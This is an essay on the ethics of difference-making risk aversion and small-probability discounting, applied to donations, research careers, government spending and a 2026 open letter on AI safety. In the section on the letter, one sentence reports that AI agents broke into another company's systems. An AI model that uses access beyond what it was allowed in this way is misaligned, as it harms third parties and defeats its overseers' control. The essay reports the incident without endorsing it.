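In another case, two people's choices are certain to do less good in total than if they had both chosen differently. Rio and Renzo each choose between two programmes. Safe saves two lives but also does a small amount of harm, set here at half a life. Risky has an even chance of saving four lives or none. The risks are opposed, so if both men choose Risky, one will save four people and the other nobody. The table shows the total good they do, in lives.

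| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

Risky does two lives' worth of good on average, and Safe does 1.5. But if each man values the good he does himself by its square root, Safe scores √1.5, or 1.22, and Risky scores half of √4, or 1. They both choose Safe and do three lives' worth of good. If they had both chosen Risky, they would have saved four people for certain, because the risk each man faced would have disappeared when their results were combined.

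Benevolent people can also get in each other's way, as when two friends who want to have lunch together go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly where the other would go. A phone call would have solved their problem, but talking would not help Rio and Renzo, because each would still prefer Safe whatever the other planned to do.

Greaves and colleagues prove that people can't be trapped like this if they have the same beliefs and all maximise the expected value of the same thing. Nobody can improve on the combination of choices with the highest expected value by changing only their own choice, so everyone will stick to it if they expect the others to. This doesn't work for Rio and Renzo, because each would abandon Risky even if he knew the other had chosen it. Greaves and colleagues conclude that their preferences are not truly benevolent.

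They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since someone could insist that even true benevolence is sometimes self-defeating. Two people who are risk-averse about the world can also fall into this kind of trap if one is more risk-averse than the other. Rio and Renzo could escape by caring about the difference they make together. But it is hard to say why the group should include only the two of them, and collective difference-making has the same problem.

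### How far the argument applies to discounting

Greaves and colleagues claim that difference-making discounting leads to very similar problems, and refer readers to Kosonen's thesis, but their own two cases do not show this. Every probability in those cases is 50 per cent, far above any sensible threshold, so a discounter would choose B over A and Risky over Safe, as an expected value maximiser would.

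But the cases are easy to adapt. Suppose there are 20,000 equally likely states, and if nobody acts, the world is worth 1 in the first state, 2 in the second and so on up to 20,000. Option A adds 1 in every state. Option B changes only the first state, raising its value from 1 to 20,001 + x. Under A, the world is equally likely to have any whole-number value from 2 to 20,001. The same is true under B, except that the best value is higher by x, so B stochastically dominates A. But B has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of making a difference, which is half of Buffon's threshold. A difference-making discounter who uses that threshold gives B a score of zero and chooses A. Under tail discounting, the two options are identical after trimming, and the tiebreaker then favors B.

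Rio and Renzo's problem also arises for discounters in a larger group. Suppose 20,000 people each choose between saving one life, which also causes harm worth a tenth of a life, and taking a ticket in a draw. Exactly one of the 20,000 tickets wins, and if someone has taken it, she saves 20,000 lives. If everyone takes a ticket, the group saves 20,000 people for certain. Discounters who use Buffon's threshold ignore their 1 in 20,000 chance of winning, so they each save one life instead and together do only 18,000 lives' worth of good.

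So discounters can go wrong in the same ways, but only when the chance of making a difference is below their threshold, whereas someone with difference-making risk aversion can go wrong even over a coin toss. She still responds to large enough stakes, though. If averting an AI catastrophe would save 10²⁴ lives, a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing so scores 100 when she takes the square root of the lives saved, against 1.58 for the nets. She would fund AI safety, but she would also pay a mugger who named a large enough number. A sceptic who wants to resist muggings needs a stronger form of risk aversion that caps how much any difference can count.

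### A possible repair

*Better difference-making views* raises the further problem that difference-making risk aversion can stop people from doing anything. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a tornado will strike only if a person acts, and a 50% chance that it will strike only if she does nothing. The two options are equally good for the world. If she is risk-averse about her own difference, she gives more weight to the tornado she might cause than to the one she might prevent, so she does nothing. Since small acts can have large and unpredictable effects, she could have the same reason to avoid almost any act. In the earlier phone call example, a discounter counts the chances of averting and causing a catastrophe, which are equal and cancel out, while a risk-averse caller puts down the phone. She may also be reluctant to talk an AI company out of a reckless plan, because the plan might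 have turned out well and she would then have made things worse.

The post suggests sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that the worst outcome of acting is compared with the worst outcome of doing nothing, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. In the coin toss, the sorted values are 0 and 10 for doing nothing, 10 and 20 for A, and 10 and 20 + x for B. A now improves on doing nothing by 10 in both comparisons, while B improves on it by 10 in the first and 10 + x in the second, so B ranks higher.

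Sorting outcomes from worst to best would also help someone who wants to ignore her own small impact on AI risk. After sorting, the phone call makes no difference because it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. A donation that lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion makes a difference in only one 10-billionth of the ranking. If she then trims the largest gains and losses, as baseline tail discounting does, she can ignore this donation without ever preferring a stochastically dominated option.

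The post concedes that sorting loses some of the view's original appeal. The sorted comparison may match a world where the coin landed heads with one where it landed tails, and nobody's act caused the difference between them. Sorting also doesn't resolve the asteroid operators' case, because each launch still raises the Earth's chance of survival by at most one in a million.

### Wanting to have achieved something

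Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who want to make a difference really want to make their own lives more meaningful. A donor who pays for malaria nets may save children's lives, but if she gives the same money to prevent extinction, her sacrifice will almost certainly be for nothing. Monton draws on this thought when he argues that an altruist should not maximise expected value in Pascalian cases.

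Greaves and colleagues answer that a person who seeks meaning through benevolence can't find it by acting against benevolence. They think a truly benevolent life would be more meaningful than "some semi-egoistic halfway house". This is a strong reply to a donor who believes she is doing as much good as she can, but a weaker one to a donor who admits she wants both a better world and a visible part in improving it. Plenty of nurses chose the job partly because they like to see patients recover, and that motive isn't confused.

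However, the wish for a meaningful gift supports the safer charity less than one might expect. At 2.5 lives for $10,000, Evie's $1,000 spent on nets would save a quarter of a life on average. If the deaths it might prevent are independent, she has only about a 22 per cent chance of saving anyone. She will probably save nobody whichever cause she chooses, and she will never find out whether she did. A 22 per cent chance is still far higher than one in a trillion trillion, but a donor who accepts a 78 per cent chance of saving nobody has already given up much of the assurance that was supposed to make the nets meaningful.

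Some defenders reply that people dislike futile efforts even when their own lives are not at stake. If a philanthropist diverted millions of dollars from malnourished children to insect farms, while thinking there was only a 1 per cent chance that insects can feel anything, onlookers might well protest that she had almost certainly wasted the money. It would likewise seem a tragic waste if humanity devoted all its resources to preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen.

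These reactions are not selfish, so the objection that difference-making is about personal glory does not apply to them. But much of their force comes from hindsight. A town that paid for a fire brigade for ten years and had no fires did not make a mistake, even though it turned out not to need the brigade. If the onlookers think the insect project was wrong from the beginning, they may simply doubt that its expected benefits were large enough.

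Another defence is that improvement is valuable in itself. A life that starts in misery and grows steadily happier seems better than one that declines but has the same total happiness, and perhaps the same is true of the world. But if improvement makes the world better, a benevolent person can include it in the value of each outcome and multiply by the probability as usual. She still has no reason to treat a small probability as zero. This defence also suits malaria nets better than AI safety, since averting a catastrophe may only keep things as they were.

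### Refusing a large sacrifice

Moral theories that reject consequentialism usually allow people to give their own lives and projects extra weight. Under such a theory, someone can turn down a career that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe without arguing that it would be a bad bet for the world. She can also refuse to give a kidney to a stranger, even if it would almost certainly save him. What she would have to give up justifies both refusals, so she doesn't need a threshold below which she can ignore small probabilities.

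The prerogative is less useful when both options cost the same. Once a donor has decided to give away $10,000, she loses no more by giving it to AI safety than by spending it on bed nets. To justify choosing the nets, she must either believe that they do more good or have some personal stake in the choice, such as the meaning she would find in it.

If meaning is her reason, she can argue that she is permitted to choose the nets, but not that they are the better choice. So she can't call someone who funds AI safety irrational, or claim that the world would go better if everybody ignored one-in-a-million chances. Greaves and colleagues criticize difference-making preferences, but they don't say that such preferences are always morally wrong.

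They do think that such preferences have less support than other departures from maximising the good. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's well-known example, Jim can save a group of prisoners only by shooting one of them himself. Most philosophers think he should shoot, but those who reject consequentialism see a powerful moral reason against it, because he would be killing an innocent person. A donor who prefers the safer of two charities would break no comparable rule by funding the riskier one. Her only moral aim is to help, and she estimates that the riskier charity would help more.

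### Distrusting the estimates

A more promising defence appeals to the quality of the evidence. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they need, a preference for known chances called ambiguity aversion. The chance that malaria nets help is better known than the chance that an AI safety grant does, because researchers have tested nets in the field but cannot rerun history without the grant to see whether it prevented a catastrophe.

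Greaves and colleagues concede that ambiguity aversion need not lead anyone to choose a stochastically dominated option. They object that it counts against working to reduce extinction risk only if the aversion is to ambiguity about the difference one makes. The risk of extinction is already highly ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think that working to reduce it makes the world's future more ambiguous. They also show that this kind of aversion can again leave a group certain to be worse off.

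In one example, Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win with the known urn saves ten lives, and a win with the unknown urn saves slightly more, say 10.5. If both women choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they should both choose the unknown urn. Suppose each thinks her chance of winning with that urn is between 40 and 60 per cent, and uses the lowest chance to value it. She values the unknown urn at 0.4 × 10.5, or 4.2 lives, and the known urn at 0.5 × 10, or five lives. Both women therefore choose the known urn and save ten lives when they could have saved 10.5.

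A person who distrusts an estimate can lower it without being averse to ambiguity. Suppose a donor has read that $10,000 reduces AI risk by 1 in 100 million, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that this figure is right and a 99 per cent chance that her money would achieve nothing. Her own estimate is then 1 in 10 billion. If she counts only people alive today, the donation saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, and the nets do more good. She reaches the sceptic's conclusion without ignoring any probability or caring whether she makes the difference herself.

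Distrust is therefore the best defence, because it supports the claim that a choice is better, and not only that it is permitted. But it does not support the same choice in every case. A donor who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the published figure was right would expect to save eight people, and would have to fund AI safety. She would also have to apply her doubts to malaria nets. Greaves has argued that nets, too, have enormous and uncertain effects on the far future, which the trials did not measure.

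### Foundations and governments

A government has no life of its own to make meaningful. It spends its citizens' money, and they care much more about surviving than about whether a particular ministry can take the credit. An official who rejected a safety programme because she wanted a visible success to look back on would be abusing her position. Citizens can reasonably object to giving up too much for a small reduction in risk, but the government can count their sacrifice as a cost of the programme.

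Separate gambles are also less risky for a large institution. A ministry that ran both Rio's programme and Renzo's would know that choosing Risky in both saves four people, so it would do so even if it were risk-averse about its own difference. This doesn't apply to a single large gamble, such as a treaty to slow AI development, which will either work or fail.

A private foundation has more freedom than a government. Its founder could have spent the money on a yacht, so she may also be free to spend it on libraries that she can visit. But a foundation that promises to do as much good as possible can't use that freedom to justify its choice of grants.

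Foundations and governments have good reason to demand evidence. An institution that never learns whether its grants work can't correct its mistakes, and it encourages applicants to promise enormous benefits that nobody will check. A funder might therefore prefer programmes with measurable results, or begin with small grants for safety research and expand the ones that go well. If it still believes, after allowing for its doubts, that a grant would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, it should count that as 80,000 lives saved in expectation and compare it with other uses of the money.

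## Which safety work each form of discounting favours

A grant that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 is worth about 80,000 lives under both expected value and tail discounting, but nothing under a difference-making rule with Buffon's threshold. The table applies tail discounting and difference-making rules to five choices about AI safety.

It assumes a baseline risk of 10 per cent and no chance that any of the acts will backfire, and it counts only the eight billion people alive today. The threshold is Buffon's 1 in 10,000. The difference-making rule is baseline tail discounting, which subtracts the threshold from the chance of averting a catastrophe. The probabilities are the rough estimates given earlier, and those for the company and the law are partly or wholly invented.

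| Choice | Chance of averting catastrophe | Lives by expected value | Lives by tail discounting | Lives by baseline tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate $10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Become a researcher in a field of 350 | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Fund a $1 billion programme | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 8 million | 7.2 million |
| Commit a company to a safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 8 million | 7.2 million |
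| Propose a national law to slow AI | 1 in 1,250 | 6.4 million | 6.4 million | 5.6 million |

With Condorcet's lower threshold, the difference-making rule would credit the researcher with about 345,000 lives.

The results also depend on the baseline risk. Suppose it is only 0.1 per cent and each act still removes the same share of it. Every chance in the table is then a hundred times smaller, and the largest is 1 in 100,000. The difference-making rule now ignores all five choices, even the government's law. Tail discounting ignores none of them, because 0.1 per cent is still ten times the threshold.

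### Losing the largest futures

Tail discounting multiplies the value of each act in the table by the same 1.0002, so it ranks them as expected value does. It can change the order when projects protect different things. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* discusses refuges, large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge saves hardly anyone alive today, so nearly all of its value comes from the future that the survivors make possible.

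Suppose a funder can pay for either a safety programme that averts extinction in 10 cases in a million or a refuge that lets humanity recover in 12 cases in a million. If F is the expected number of future lives at stake, the programme is worth 10/1,000,000 × (8 billion + F) and the refuge is worth 12/1,000,000 × F. The refuge is better if F is above 40 billion, so someone who maximises expected value and puts F at 10²⁴ should fund the refuge.

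A tail discounter may count far fewer future lives. If she ignores space settlement and digital minds, and thinks the risk of extinction is 31 per cent a century, F is 25 billion. The programme then saves 330,000 lives and the refuge 300,000. At a risk of 1 in 6 a century, F is 63 billion and the refuge again saves more lives than the programme, though only slightly.

### Large actors and people close to decisions

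Difference-making discounting can lead to opposite conclusions about the same work, depending on who decides and how much they decide at once. Suppose the foundation's $1 billion pays for 100 equally effective grants of $10 million. If the board votes on the whole programme, its decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and most of that chance counts under the rule. If an official considers each grant separately, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and none of those chances count.

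Coordination among companies can do real additional good. In the table, one company's safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, partly because a competitor might cause one anyway. Suppose five equally dangerous companies account for the whole 10 per cent risk and all adopt the safeguard. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of working everywhere, their joint chance of averting a catastrophe is 1 in 100. That is twice the sum of their chances when each acts alone, because no company is left without the safeguard. An expected-value calculation therefore also favours such an agreement, whereas it gives no advantage to approving 100 grants with one vote.

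The rule also favours people with unusual influence. If a law would lower the risk by 8 percentage points, a person's chance of averting a catastrophe by promoting it reaches Buffon's threshold only if she has at least a 1 in 800 chance of getting it passed. The chair of the right legislative committee may have that chance, but a volunteer who telephones voters almost certainly doesn't. A graduate who follows the rule might therefore try to become an official instead of a researcher, even if she would do more good on average through research.

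### When the harm is not all or nothing

The donor in the table scores zero because the model allows only two outcomes, a catastrophe that kills everyone or no catastrophe. Her donation can therefore do good only by preventing the catastrophe, and all 80 lives she saves in expectation come from a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so.

Suppose instead that the number of deaths depends on how well people have prepared, and that her donation saves 800 people if an AI disaster happens. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the donation still saves 80 lives in expectation. But it now has a 10 per cent chance of making a difference, so its value under baseline tail discounting is 79.9 lives.

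Safety work may reduce both graded harms and the risk of an all-or-nothing catastrophe. If even 3 or 4 per cent of the donation's expected benefit comes from reducing graded harms, the donation does more good under the difference-making rule than malaria nets, which save 2.5 lives. The sceptic therefore has to defend the strong claim that almost all of the benefit depends on averting the catastrophe entirely.

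Some people who worry about AI think that a system powerful enough to defeat humanity would leave no survivors if its goals were even slightly wrong, so partial success at controlling it would be useless, whereas each reduction in global warming prevents some damage. Other people think that AI could also go moderately badly, or that humanity could survive and how good its future is would depend on how well AI systems do what people want. Slowing AI development might also postpone a catastrophe without preventing it, and a year's delay would give eight billion people another year of life.

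Even when harm seems to come in degrees, a contribution may help only if it pushes the total past some threshold. A shop may cut its chicken order only after sales fall by thousands, so one customer who stops buying chicken will probably make no difference. An extra month of safety research may likewise change nothing unless it completes a usable method. Under difference-making discounting, such work counts only if it does some good in a fair share of possible cases, not only on average.

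This makes the rule favour work on lesser AI harms, such as accidents and cyberattacks, over work that matters only if it is decisive. For example, one grant might have a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting extinction, and another a 1 in 5 chance of preventing an accident that would kill 100 people. The first saves 400,000 lives in expectation and the second saves 20. With Buffon's threshold, the rule favours the second. Someone who doubts the estimate for the first grant might reasonably choose the second, but the rule requires that choice even if the estimate is beyond dispute.

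### How risk aversion changes the ranking of causes

People who are averse to the risk of making no difference often favour the same projects as difference-making discounters. For the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy estimated how much good $1,000 does in several causes, then calculated how different kinds of risk aversion change their ranking.

Duffy included two hypothetical projects for reducing existential risk. The risky one has a larger expected benefit than the cautious one, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She modelled each project twice, assuming that its effects last 100 to 1,000 years in one version and 10,000 to 100,000 years in the other.

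The table gives some of her scores in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit for $1,000, and a score of −5 means more than 100,000 units of harm. The units differ between models, so comparisons make most sense within a column.

| Use of $1,000 | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference or causing harm | Averse to uncertainty about the effect on risk | Averse to the worst states of the world |
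|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, long effects | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Cautious project, long effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky project, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Cautious project, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second column of scores counts only catastrophes that a project averts or causes, and gives extra weight to the worst results. All four existential risk projects then score worse than doing nothing. In the third column, any reduction in the probability of catastrophe has value, but pessimistic estimates of its size get extra weight. The cautious projects keep their scores, while the risky ones again score worse than doing nothing. With an aversion to the worst states of the world, all four projects have positive scores, and the long-lasting ones rank highest.

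Even mild difference-making risk aversion is enough to reject existential risk work in this model. Someone who maximises expected value would choose a gamble that might save 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain if the gamble had more than a 1 per cent chance of success. Duffy finds that a person who requires at least a 3 per cent chance to take that gamble would fund none of the four projects.

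A simple formula shows how such a mild aversion can have a large effect. It ranks an act's results from worst to best and raises the probability of doing at least as well as each one to the power of 1.31. A 3 per cent chance of success then counts as about 1 per cent. The earlier donation had 3 chances in a million of averting a catastrophe and 1 in a million of causing one. Under the formula, the chance of averting one counts as only 0.06 in a million and the chance of causing one as 1.3 in a million, so donating is much worse than keeping the money. A discounter with Buffon's threshold would ignore both chances and consider only the cost of donating.

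Difference-making risk aversion also counts against risky projects in other causes. Duffy considered a campaign that had about a 24 per cent chance of securing road safety laws in developing countries. The campaign does roughly as much good on average as malaria nets, but even low to moderate aversion of this kind cuts its relative value by at least half.

Duffy did not model AI safety, and she describes many of her inputs as guesses. Her models also leave out contributions that avert a catastrophe only in combination with other projects, because she thinks these are hard to represent. Much of AI safety may consist of such contributions, so her negative scores are weak evidence against AI safety work. They do show that a project's chance of backfiring matters a great deal to anyone with this attitude.

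### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Governments have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. Shulman and Thornley argue that this method justifies far more spending on catastrophic risk, even if future generations don't matter. They consider a set of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

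They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the measures lower its probability over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below nine billion, the average American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or 0.055 points. For 330 million Americans, this saves

330,000,000 × 0.00055 = 181,500 lives in expectation.

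American agencies convert such figures into money using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million. The measures are worth $1.27 trillion at that value, which is the lowest the Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley then assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate the government recommends. This leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

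About 80 per cent of the benefit, worth $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point reduction is more realistic, which gives more than $5 of benefit per dollar spent. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is over $20 per dollar.

The estimate of the measures' effect is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement, but a fairly modest one, because they put the risk over the decade at about 1.85 per cent and the measures need to remove only about a twentieth of that.

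A government that used difference-making discounting could still approve the programme, because the programme's 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe is ten times Buffon's threshold. If baseline tail discounting removes a tenth of the benefit, about $581 billion remains, which exceeds the cost.

It is less clear whether the AI measures would pass Buffon's threshold by themselves. If they contribute in proportion to their cost, they lower the risk by only 1 in 40,000, which Buffon would ignore. If they contribute in proportion to AI's share of the danger, which is more than half on the estimates that Shulman and Thornley use, they lower it by about 1 in 1,800, which is well above the threshold. Shulman and Thornley don't divide the reduction between the measures, so their argument supports the whole programme more firmly than it supports each part.

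The pandemic measures have an advantage because they would also help with smaller disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual risk of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think the measures they propose would cost less and achieve more. This argument doesn't rely on an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened. AI measures would be easier to defend in the same way if they also prevented common, measurable harms.

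Ordinary citizens have little reason to campaign for the programme out of self-interest, because each would bear much of the burden of campaigning and receive a small part of the benefit. Countries face a milder version of this problem. A $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would cost too much for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but a group of countries could share the cost and all gain.

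*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that society should pay far more to avoid an AI catastrophe. It finds that even if the risk were about 1 per cent, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. But the calculation assumes that this spending would remove the risk entirely, so a government must still estimate how much its own spending would reduce the risk.

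### One signature, one letter and one government

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

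To see how the unit matters, suppose that a strong government response would have a 1 in 50 chance of averting a catastrophe, and that the letter had a 1 in 100 chance of bringing about that response. Both numbers are invented. If every signature contributed equally, the chances would be:

| What one assesses | Chance of averting catastrophe | Tail discounting | Difference-making discounting with Buffon's threshold |
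|---|---|---|---|
| One signature | 1 in 5.7 million | Counts | Ignores |
| The whole letter | 1 in 5,000 | Counts | Counts |
| The government's response | 1 in 50 | Counts | Counts |

Signing would save about 1,400 lives in expectation, for a few minutes' work and perhaps some trouble with an employer. An employee who ignored chances below Buffon's threshold would see no benefit in signing, although she would see one in the letter as a whole. The group's chance of making a difference matters to her decision only if she accepts some form of collective difference-making or takes her own choice as evidence of what her colleagues will do.

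Some signatures probably mattered more than others. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. On the invented figures, a signature would need 40 times the average influence to reach Condorcet's threshold, and half the influence of the entire letter to reach Buffon's. People like Amodei and Pachocki can also do much more than sign, because they help decide what their companies build.

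The letter describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but any company that does so alone risks defeat. Companies can still take some steps alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused its model training after its AI agents broke into another company's systems that month. But a temporary pause sets a company back much less than falling permanently behind, so it doesn't show that a company would keep a commitment that put it at a serious disadvantage while its competitors carried on.

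It is hard to say whether the letter changed anything. Altman also said that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. Some of the pressure on the government might therefore have existed without the letter. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the break-in had also alarmed people inside and outside the industry.

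The government has since taken some steps on AI safety, though the letter may not have caused them. By December, AI companies had promised the White House that they would appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. President Trump still maintained that nobody could put a brake on AI development. American and Chinese officials had discussed a system to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Auditors and warnings may reduce risk, but they would not by themselves let governments control the pace of AI research.

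A binding law faces further obstacles. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs to advance in the Senate after the 2026 elections. He considers overriding a presidential veto much harder, since that would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He expects narrower measures, such as protecting AI models from theft, to have a better chance.

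Even a successful law would avert a catastrophe only if companies in other countries didn't cause one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, the United States could slow AI development without first reaching an agreement with China. That would raise the government's chance of averting a catastrophe, and therefore also the letter's chance and each signer's.
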